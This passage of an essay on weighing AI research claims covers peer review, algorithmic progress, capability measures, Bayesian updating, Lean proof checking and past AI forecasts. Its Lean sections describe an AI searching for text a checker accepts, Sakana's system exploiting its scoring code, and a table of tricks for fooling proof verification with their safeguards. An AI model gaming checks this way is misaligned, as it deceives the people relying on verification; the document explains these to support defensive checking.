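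In 2021 the conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the two committees reached different decisions on 23% of them. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since the first experiment, but the decisions were no more arbitrary. This is evidence against the idea that growth had ruined peer review by 2021, though submissions have more than doubled since then. The experiments also measured only agreement, and two committees can agree to accept a paper because they overlooked the same weak baseline.

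Crowding may also affect which ideas get noticed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014. They argue that readers with too many new papers to follow fall back on the famous ones, and that new ideas arriving too fast crowd each other out. They compared years in which a field published few papers with years in which it published many:

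| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work more than they build on it | 49% | 13% |
| Typical time for a successful paper to join the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | Less than 1 year |

A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the older work it drew on. In electrical engineering, the least-cited half of papers received 44% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, but only slightly more than 20% when it published 100,000.

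Chu and Evans found that a field's size has an effect beyond that of its age, but they could not rule out every other explanation. Their data also end before most of the growth in machine learning. A more serious problem is that citations are a poor measure of progress. The most-cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has been the most cited every year since 1982. It describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, which laboratories kept using while the field changed. Chu and Evans concede that nobody would call molecular biology stagnant over that period. Machine learning papers cite the Adam optimizer for much the same reason.

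Their results do suggest a problem that the other evidence leaves out. Researchers in a crowded field may overlook good ideas as well as believe bad ones, and a paper that doesn't attract attention within a year may never be reconsidered.

### Fast checking and heavy use

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that machine learning researchers progress rapidly because of how they work. They share data, share code that others can run, and compete on defined tasks with a public leaderboard. Donoho says these three practices have to occur together. When they do, a researcher can rerun somebody else's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing, and publish the new score. He calls this "frictionless reproducibility".

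Problems arise when any one of these practices is missing. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ended in 2009, competitors had the same data and goal but did not have to share their code, so others could not easily build on their work. Much clinical research has methods and goals but no shared data, because patient records are private. When researchers share data and code but have no common task, few outsiders have a reason to rerun the analysis.

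Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that researchers try to replicate less than 1% of psychological studies. Partial replication is much more common in machine learning, because researchers often repeat part of the original work when they use a published method as a baseline or starting point, even if nobody calls this replication. Checks are also getting easier to run, and automatic baselines like those of Ellington and colleagues could in principle accompany every submission.

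Heavy use is another test, and it does not depend on reviewers. Large developers had money at stake and could try the supposedly faster rivals of AdamW on their own models. A count of papers would have suggested ten advances, but these developers acted as if there had been almost none. They may have been too cautious about Muon, which some of them later adopted.

Donoho argues from experience and does not measure how much the three practices contribute. He also concedes that some contests are so close that a random set of tweaks can win through noise, and that competition produces lasting knowledge only if a community examines the winning methods. Rerunning shared code repeats any fault in the shared data, such as leaked test answers. Using a method mostly tests whether it works and seldom why.

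A faster field probably produces less reliable new claims, because more teams are trying things and each has less time to check its results. But the many teams can also find out sooner whether a claim is right, if they have the code, the data and a reason to look. This week's preprints therefore call for more caution than methods that many groups have used for two years.

### How false gains and rapid progress coexist

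Many reported gains could be false even though AI systems have improved so much, partly because small gains add up to less than people expect and other things matter more.

Suppose five papers published over three years each claim to make training 1.4 times as fast, and the speedups multiply when the methods are combined. Someone who believes all five expects a total speedup of 1.4^5, or 5.4 times. If each method's true speedup is 1.1, the total is only 1.1^5, or 1.6 times. Developers may also have bought more computing power over those three years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, or about 69 over three years. Combined with the true speedups, that growth is equivalent to 111 times as much computing as at the start, compared with the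 371 times the believer expected. The improvement is about 70% smaller than expected, but the models of the third year are still far better than those of the first.

Even when improvements are real, their combined gain is rarely as large as the product of their individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from small language models and measured how much more computing the models then needed to reach the same loss. The individual savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements needed only 7.9 times less computing than the older design. Presumably, several of the improvements fixed the same weakness.

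Gundlach and colleagues mainly asked where past progress came from. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the individual improvements they tested cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. They therefore looked for changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computing. They defined the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C / f(C) computing to do as well as the old method does with C.

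They identified two such changes. The first replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer. In their experiments the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the largest models of 2023 gave a factor of 352, on the assumption that developers still divided their computing between model size and training text according to a 2020 recipe, which favoured models that were too large for their data. The second change, the corrected recipe from the Chinchilla study of 2022, added a factor of 3.7.

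| Source of the gain, up to 2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they could account for | About 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

Two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. Matching the estimated effect of the transformer would take about 62 separate improvements of 10% each, even if their gains compounded fully. Dozens of papers about small gains could therefore be wrong without much effect on the overall trend.

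The factor of 352 is uncertain because it comes from models with at most 29 million parameters and assumes that the trend holds for models thousands of times larger. The total also falls short of the earlier estimate of 22,000, though that estimate may be about ten times too high, according to a critique that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The finding that a few changes dominate is more believable than the exact numbers.

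Their work also shows that a measured rate of progress depends on the baseline, even when nobody has made a mistake. Each larger transformer seems to bring a further gain in efficiency over the LSTM, because the gap between the two widens with size. But the same series of models may show no algorithmic progress when the baseline is an earlier transformer.

### Measures of overall progress in 2026

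A claim about a whole field needs evidence other than a tally of papers. Some research groups test each important model in the same way when it comes out, and have no method of their own to promote. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than it did before. The change roughly coincides with developers' turn to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In November 2026 the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend of about 14 points a year.

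METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

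Leaked questions and training aimed at popular tests can also inflate these measures, but such errors alone seem unlikely to explain a rise from one hour to 27. The exact rates are less certain. A thermometer's degrees are all the same size, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units. A rise from 160 to 170 on an index may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 150 to 160. The evidence that progress continued is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it became "90% faster".

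Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who also led the work behind the 2020 recipe, describes the causes differently from Gundlach and colleagues. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, he wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than growth in computing to the recent rise in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, and outside estimates of that number had typically been too high.

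This contradicts the older history less directly than it seems to. Gundlach and colleagues studied the first stage of training up to 2023, while much of recent models' ability comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage. Kaplan also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can use a lot of it on experiments to find better algorithms, then train the final model with relatively little. Even so, the account is a company's description of its own work, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

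METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Donoho's case for fast science depends on shared code and data, but some of the fastest work in the field is now done without them.

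## How to weigh a claim from a single paper

Readers often have to judge a claim before anybody has repeated the experiment or used the method for long. They can still do it reasonably well with five steps and some rough arithmetic:

1. State the exact claim, including what the new method beat, on which data and by how much.
2. Find the base rate, which is the share of similar past claims that proved true.
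3. List the ways the result could have come about if the claim were false.
4. Cross out the ones that the paper rules out.
5. Name the next test that would settle the question.

Before another student ran the missing ablation, Mara claimed in her preprint about birds that adding the zoom raises the program's accuracy on this benchmark by 1.4 points. That claim is specific enough for an experiment to contradict, while the press release's "studies birds the way experts do" is too vague to test.

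Base rates vary a lot between subjects. No optimizer in the Stanford tests reached the twofold speedup that many inventors had claimed, but three of the four structure-design methods that Yang and Wang could compare fairly kept at least part of their advantage. A base rate from retests like these rarely fits the next paper, so it is safer to try a low and a high one and see whether the conclusion changes.

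If the zoom does nothing, Mara's gain could still come from lucky runs, a badly tuned baseline, leaked photographs, faulty scoring code or failed experiments that she left out. Her average over five seeds makes lucky runs unlikely. The baseline may still be badly tuned, because she copied its score from elsewhere and never ran her own program without the zoom. Twenty more seeds would give much the same average whether or not the zoom works, so running them would waste computing time. The ablation would give different results in the two cases, and it takes only a few days.

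### Updating with numbers

Bayes' rule shows how far a result should change a reader's mind:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose 10% of new ideas of some kind really beat a well-tuned baseline. A true idea beats a baseline on default settings 90% of the time. A false one does so 50% of the time, since one of two equally good methods has to come out ahead. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Then an outside group repeats the comparison with a tuned baseline, which a true idea passes 80% of the time and a false one 10%, for a ratio of 8. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show what each kind of evidence is worth. Out of 1,000 ideas:

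| Evidence so far | True ideas | False ideas | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A win over a default baseline | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| The same, plus an independent replication with a tuned baseline | 72 | 45 | 62% |

If the replication fails instead, the probability drops to about 4%.

The paper's own result raises the probability that the idea is a real improvement only from 10% to 17%. That is a reason for caution, but not for ignoring such papers. Somebody who dismissed all 540 winning ideas would be right 450 times but would miss 90 real improvements. A 17% chance may be enough for a researcher who can try the method in an afternoon, but it is too low for a company about to spend millions of dollars on a training run.

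The answer also depends on the base rate. Both pieces of evidence together raise the probability to only 23% if the base rate is 2%, but to 86% if it is 30%. One more independent replication with a ratio of 8 would raise these figures to 70% and 98%, so people who start with very different estimates should move closer to agreement as evidence arrives.

If the base rate comes from *published* claims, nearly all of those papers also reported a win, so the base rate already includes that evidence and the first update would count it twice. The likelihood ratio must also reflect the experiment the researchers actually ran. If they compared the best of ten runs of their method with a single run of the baseline, even a worthless idea would nearly always win. The ratio is then barely above 1, and the win raises the probability from 10% to about 11%.

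A replication can also share the original's faults. If the outside group uses the same leaked test questions and 70% of the false ideas therefore pass, the ratio falls from 8 to 1.14, and the probability rises only from 17% to 19%.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, claim by claim

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving network from 2025, has a reported score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, which its paper attributes to the network's slow and fast modules. The score and this explanation need separate judgements.

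If HRM's score were false progress, the most likely reason would be that the model fitted the public puzzles too closely. But HRM also solved 32 of ARC Prize's 100 hidden puzzles. With a true success rate of only 10%, it would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of solving at least that many, so this one test nearly settled that HRM could solve a good share of such puzzles. Its fall from 41% on the public puzzles to 32% on the hidden ones is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be mostly chance.

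HRM's reported score was hardly any evidence that its two modules were the main cause. Any other effective ingredient would have produced the same score, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The paper's comparison with general-purpose language models, such as o3-mini-high at 34.5%, didn't help either, because those models differ from HRM in almost every respect. Suppose a reader gave the two-module explanation a 20% chance. ARC Prize found that an ordinary transformer did nearly as well. That result might have had a 10% chance if the modules were the main cause and an 80% chance if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then 1/8, which lowers the probability of the two-module explanation from 20% to about 3%.

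The same tests suggested that HRM's performance came instead from repeatedly revising its draft answers. HRM trained on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, as well as on other puzzles. When ARC Prize left out the other puzzles, HRM still scored 31%. This narrows the claim about reasoning, because it means most of HRM's ability came from practice on the particular puzzles in the test rather than from general skills learned elsewhere.

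Another researcher's smaller Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) then kept the revision, dropped the two modules and still scored higher, which is evidence that revision was the main cause. The test was not fully independent, because TRM relied on similar training data and on voting among many answers. If a reader had given revision a 60% chance of being the main cause and assigned TRM's result a likelihood ratio of 4, the probability would rise to 86%.

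### Blind contests

One result can be enough to support a claim when the test rules out nearly every other explanation. In a blind contest, for example, the organisers keep the answers secret and score every entry the same way. The baselines are rival entries, which their own inventors have tuned as well as they can.

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's first five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. With 100,000 test images, chance would typically shift this error rate by about 0.1 percentage points, so luck could not explain a lead of almost 11. The winning entry used extra training images, but a version without them still had an error rate of only 16.4%. A reader could believe in the advance at once, even though nobody yet knew which parts of the method mattered.

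AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, passed a similar test in 2020. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the CASP contest have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or are about to, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequence of each protein's building blocks. The shapes were not public, so they could not have leaked into the training data. The main score measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the predicted positions match the real ones. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. In the contest's combined ranking, it had 244 points and the next team had 91.

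DeepMind published the full method only in July 2021, more than seven months later. Until then outsiders could not rerun the program, but they had good reason to believe the score. The contest could not show why AlphaFold succeeded, or how well it would do on other tasks, such as predicting how a protein's shape changes when a drug binds to it.

Keeping a test's answers secret does not help if a team can submit as often as it likes, because the team can pick the best of many results as easily as on a public test. In 2015 the ImageNet organisers barred a team at the Chinese company Baidu for a year because it had sent about 200 entries to the test server through several accounts, when the rules allowed two a week.

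### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics can also settle a claim quickly. The logic problem 3-SAT is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition mentions at most three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it by finding a method that needs only 2^o(n) steps, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

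The result covers inputs of every size, so no benchmark could have established it. OpenAI published a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, and one of its internal models had found the central algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release. The claim soon rested on several arguments, so an error in one piece of Lean code could no longer overturn it.

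Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, checks the proofs. If it works correctly, any complete proof it accepts is valid, however the author found it. But an AI that searches for any text the checker will accept may find a fault in the checker, just as Sakana's system found one in its scoring code. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a program called Comparator for checking them in high-risk cases.

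The judge writes a trusted file that contains the statement, and the other party supplies a file with the proof. Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes how the program builds both files in a sandbox (an environment that limits what they can change on the computer), compares the statements and definitions, checks the axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again. Adamczewski and Bloom used it for their benchmark of Erdős problems, with these safeguards:

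| Trick | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Altering the AI's own copy of Lean or its library | Only the text of the proof leaves the environment where the AI works |
| Hiding harmful code that runs while Lean builds the proof | Comparator builds it in the sandbox and reaches its verdict outside |
| Proving a similar but easier statement | The statement must be identical to the trusted one |
| Redefining a term to make the statement trivial | Every definition behind the statement must match as well |
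| Assuming the result, or leaving a gap | The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Going around the kernel | Comparator replays the entire proof through it |

The check still depends on the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox all working, and on the judge having written the right statement. A judge can also create a loophole by leaving a definition for the submitter to fill in. If the task is to say whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, a submitter could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and then correctly prove that the two are equivalent, without settling whether the hypothesis is true.

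### The Collatz "disproof"

The kernel itself failed in July 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that contained no gaps and passed the kernel. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Computers have confirmed this for all starting numbers up to more than 10^20.

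skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what went wrong. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped any parameter that the type's fields did not use, and so never checked it. Somebody could put a malformed expression there and derive a contradiction. From a contradiction, Lean can prove anything, including that the Collatz conjecture is false. The usual front end would have caught the malformed expression, but the author of a proof can write code that sends a definition directly to the kernel.

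Comparator would not have helped, because it relies on the same kernel, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms. A separately written checker, nanoda, inspected the spot the kernel left unchecked, but it had a different fault, and the "disproof" exploited both. Nanoda's developers had repaired that fault only a week before the kernel bug was discovered. Anyone using the version from before the repair would have seen two independent checkers accept a false proof.

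On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers posted a fix an hour later. So the Collatz conjecture remains open. According to a comment in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar had used the bug "cheekily" to help launch a company with its own verified checker. The commenter wrote that everyone who reviewed the proof, including the AI model Claude, could see that it was a cheat, but bet that within a year a false Lean proof would survive review by both people and AI.

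That bet has some basis, because AI has become good at finding such faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol, though that one did not affect Comparator. In September the developers fixed three more faults that allowed false proofs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using internal models. One of the resulting false proofs also passed nanoda, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). All three faults required deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in good faith, but they are a reason to check AI-written proofs with current versions of at least two separate checkers.

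### Whether the formal statement matches the problem

Even when a proof checker's kernel works correctly, it can confirm only the statement it is given, which may not be the intended one. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A straightforward way to write this in Lean gives a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

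An expert would spot that error in two lines of code, but some statements need many more lines because they depend on definitions that Lean's main library lacks. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 additional lines. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

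Sometimes the code doesn't cover a paper's main result. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard counted around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. These papers may well be correct, but the accompanying Lean code is weak evidence for their main theorems. Buzzard had no particular reason to expect the release to fail the checks he describes, but many of the papers had not yet been through all of them.

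A dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture shows how hard it can be to settle such doubts by pointing to more code. The conjecture concerns infinite groups with two properties. In an ICC group, every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, and property (T) is a strong kind of rigidity. From any group G one can build an algebra of operators, L(G), called its group von Neumann algebra. The conjecture, as Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, states it, was that for groups with both properties

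L(G) ≅ L(H) implies G ≅ H,

where ≅ means "has the same structure as". On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof among ten new results, all with Lean code. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) pointed out that mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem.

In September a paper on PhilArchive, a philosophy archive, called the disproof invalid. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted its abstract, which claims that the paper traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and found "two independent paths to failure". The paper also came with Lean code that had no errors or gaps, and it concluded that the conjecture "remains open".

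Both sides could now say that Lean had accepted their work. If Lean's checker was sound, each side had proved what its code stated, and the disagreement had to be about what those statements meant, which another successful check could not settle.

Other counterexamples settled whether the conjecture was true. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026), a paper from August, gives a pair of groups that violates it, and also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T). An unsigned paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, writes out a pair in full. The elements of one group are pairs (n, g), where n is a list of four whole numbers and g is a matrix from a certain family. In the other group they are

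(n + ½W(g), g),

where W(g) is a list of whole numbers calculated from the matrix. No relabelling of the elements can remove the half-unit shifts, so the groups are different. In the algebras, however, suitable functions can absorb the shifts, and the two algebras have the same structure.

The argument takes about ten pages, including proofs that both groups are ICC and have property (T), so a specialist can check it without reading 37,000 lines of code. The conjecture is therefore false, and Weisstein lists it as disproved. Even if the alleged fault in OpenAI's construction were real, the objection's conclusion that the conjecture remains open would still be wrong.

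Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so a successful check doesn't show that the written proof is right. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a problem they rank as harder than deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't show how often real translations go wrong. If the formal statement is correct, a valid Lean proof establishes the theorem even if it differs from the written proof. But a mathematician who wants to build on the written argument has to check it separately.

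A proof checker also can't establish who deserves credit. Scientific American reported that another of the ten August results, on packing spheres in very high-dimensional spaces, depends on an argument that a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator published in 2016 but that OpenAI's paper presented as original.

### Signs that a result will replicate

Most machine learning papers contain neither a blind test nor a complete proof, and no outside group has repeated their experiments, so readers have to rely on weaker evidence.

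Edward Raff looked for such signs in 2019 by trying to implement 255 machine learning papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without using the original code. He counted an attempt as a success if the new program confirmed at least three quarters of the paper's claims. By that standard, 63.5% of the attempts succeeded. This is higher than the 10% in the worked example partly because Raff was asking an easier question. A new program can confirm that a method beats the paper's baseline even if that baseline was weak.

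Raff was more likely to reproduce papers that were easy to read, listed their hyperparameters and needed little computing power, and less likely to reproduce those with many equations. Newer papers did no worse than older ones. When Raff emailed authors with questions, about 85% of the attempts succeeded if the authors replied, and about 4% if they did not. The replies may have supplied missing details, so this doesn't mean that authors who reply do better research. Raff also chose the papers out of personal interest, and it is hard to judge a paper's readability fairly after struggling to make its method work.

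Other researchers' opinions are also somewhat informative. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a study replicates, so the price can be used to estimate the probability that it will. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings from psychology, economics and other social sciences. About half of the findings replicated, and the markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. Surveys of the same experts were almost as informative. Findings with stronger statistical evidence in the original paper were also more likely to replicate.

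If the markets erred equally often in both directions, a favourable forecast would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.73 / 0.27 = 2.7. It would raise a claim's probability from 17% to 35%, which makes it useful evidence but much weaker than an actual replication. Traders also can't see a fault that the paper hides, so they could have looked at the design of the MIT materials study and bet on it confidently.

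*A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) argues that released code is a poor sign of a paper's reliability, although many conferences encourage releasing it and reviewers often treat it as a good sign. Rerunning the code may repeat its mistakes, and people who can download it have less reason to check whether the paper describes it correctly. The main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers. Researchers studied and reused its code for six years before anyone publicly documented that the code did not follow the steps described in the word2vec paper.

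Raff and Farris suggest that withholding code can help a field, because a method then spreads only if others can rebuild it from the description. They admit they lack good evidence for this. Outsiders who quickly checked HRM and Sakana's GPU programs relied on what both groups had released.

Released code is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true, but it makes the next test much easier. If Mara had posted her program with the preprint, another student could have retrained it without the zoom within days, instead of a year later.

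## How predictions made after early results have turned out

People use new results to predict what will happen next, and some of these predictions had deadlines that have passed, so we can check them. The most famous came from researchers who expected too much after an early success. Since 2021, though, forecasters who gave numbers have more often underestimated progress in AI than overestimated it.

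### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The text, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions "to be realized within the next ten years".

The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) show that these predictions were based on only a few programs. One program could learn to tell the letter O from the letter A, another found proofs of theorems, and another designed small electric motors. One played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were "still very few".

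| Prediction for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra; AI proved far more important theorems in 2026 |
| A computer would write music in which critics found "considerable aesthetic value" | Not by 1967; later cases depend on the critic |
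| Most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about them | Most still aren't |

Simon and Newell were right that computers would beat the chess champion and prove new theorems, but chess took four times as long as they expected. The programs of 1957 showed that a computer could play some chess, but nobody yet had the series of measurements needed to estimate how quickly its play would improve. By 1990 such measurements existed, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil projected from the steady rise in chess programs' ratings that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. One did so in 1997.

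### The perceptron in the newspapers

In July 1958 the US Navy and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network simulated on an IBM computer. After about fifty trials it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The only prediction the article dated was that the Navy expected to finish a first machine able to read and write in about a year, for $100,000, but no such machine existed a year later.

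Rosenblatt (1962) compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained of a headline about a Frankenstein monster. But Rosenblatt had exaggerated too. In a laboratory magazine the same summer as their reports, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that the world was "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognise its surroundings without any human training.

The perceptron of 1958 could not have done this. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a simple perceptron responds if

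w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t,

where training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. Suppose it should respond when exactly one input is 1 and the other is 0. It then needs w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It must also stay silent when both inputs are 0, which requires t ≥ 0, and when both are 1, which requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. No numbers can do all of this, because w₁ > t and w₂ > t together give w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t is at least t when t is not negative.

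In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that proved limits of this kind for simple networks. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a standard textbook's account that funding for neural network research then "dwindled to almost nothing". But adding a second layer of units removes the problem with two inputs, and networks with many layers now recognise faces and translate speech. The funders of the 1970s expected too little because of a proof about one simple design, after the reporters of 1958 had expected too much from one small demonstration.

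### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose laboratory had produced AlexNet four years earlier, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." According to a trainee radiologist's essay in The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be 10 years." That set the deadline at 2021, or 2026 at the latest.

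Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the two other AI researchers on stage did not object. He also separates Hinton's prediction from the advice to stop training people, a useful distinction because the two have turned out differently.

Hinton's advice was clearly bad, because hospitals that followed it would now have a severe shortage of radiologists. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports an official US projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The Mayo Clinic's staff of radiologists grew by 55% after 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Fortune*.

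The prediction is harder to judge. American regulators have cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, and on some narrow tasks programs read images about as well as specialists. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history and discuss it with other doctors. In The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton admits he focused too narrowly on image analysis and says AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". In a June 2026 interview (Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*), Hinton summed up the 2016 prediction as radiologists no longer reading scans after about five years, and in that form it was wrong.

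AI can make radiologists more efficient without reducing the number needed. If each radiologist reads 20% more scans with AI while the number of scans rises by 30%, a hospital needs about 8% more radiologists (1.3 / 1.2 ≈ 1.08). CNN's experts attribute the growing demand to doctors' use of imaging and to an ageing population, neither of which could be learned from a program's score on a set of images.

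### The first-step fallacy

Simon and Newell made the kind of mistake that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit it when they treat success with a simple system as the first step towards an intelligent machine, although nothing guarantees that further steps exist.

Dreyfus first attacked AI research in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor but concluded that its criticisms of the methods of the time were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Those methods did fail in the way Dreyfus described. One researcher who came to MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974 later recalled that the lab's methods had worked in simple demonstrations but "didn't seem to work" on larger problems.

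An early success should make people somewhat more confident in an approach, much as a win over a default baseline does for a new method, but it doesn't guarantee that the approach will succeed. Simon and Newell overestimated this kind of evidence and behaved as if a few early programs had nearly settled the question. Someone who dismisses every early success as a first-step fallacy treats it as no evidence at all, and will miss the approaches that work.

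Dreyfus also tended to describe the limits of a method as limits of computers. In the 1965 report, he often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when, as Muehlhauser notes, the context shows that he meant a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s. As late as 2012, before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that autumn, Dreyfus saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible.

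Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for another such claim, that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert's version may be unfair, since Muehlhauser found that AI researchers often misrepresented Dreyfus. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot played table tennis against people and beat all the beginners but lost to all the advanced players.

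### Go, a "wall" and the Erdős problems

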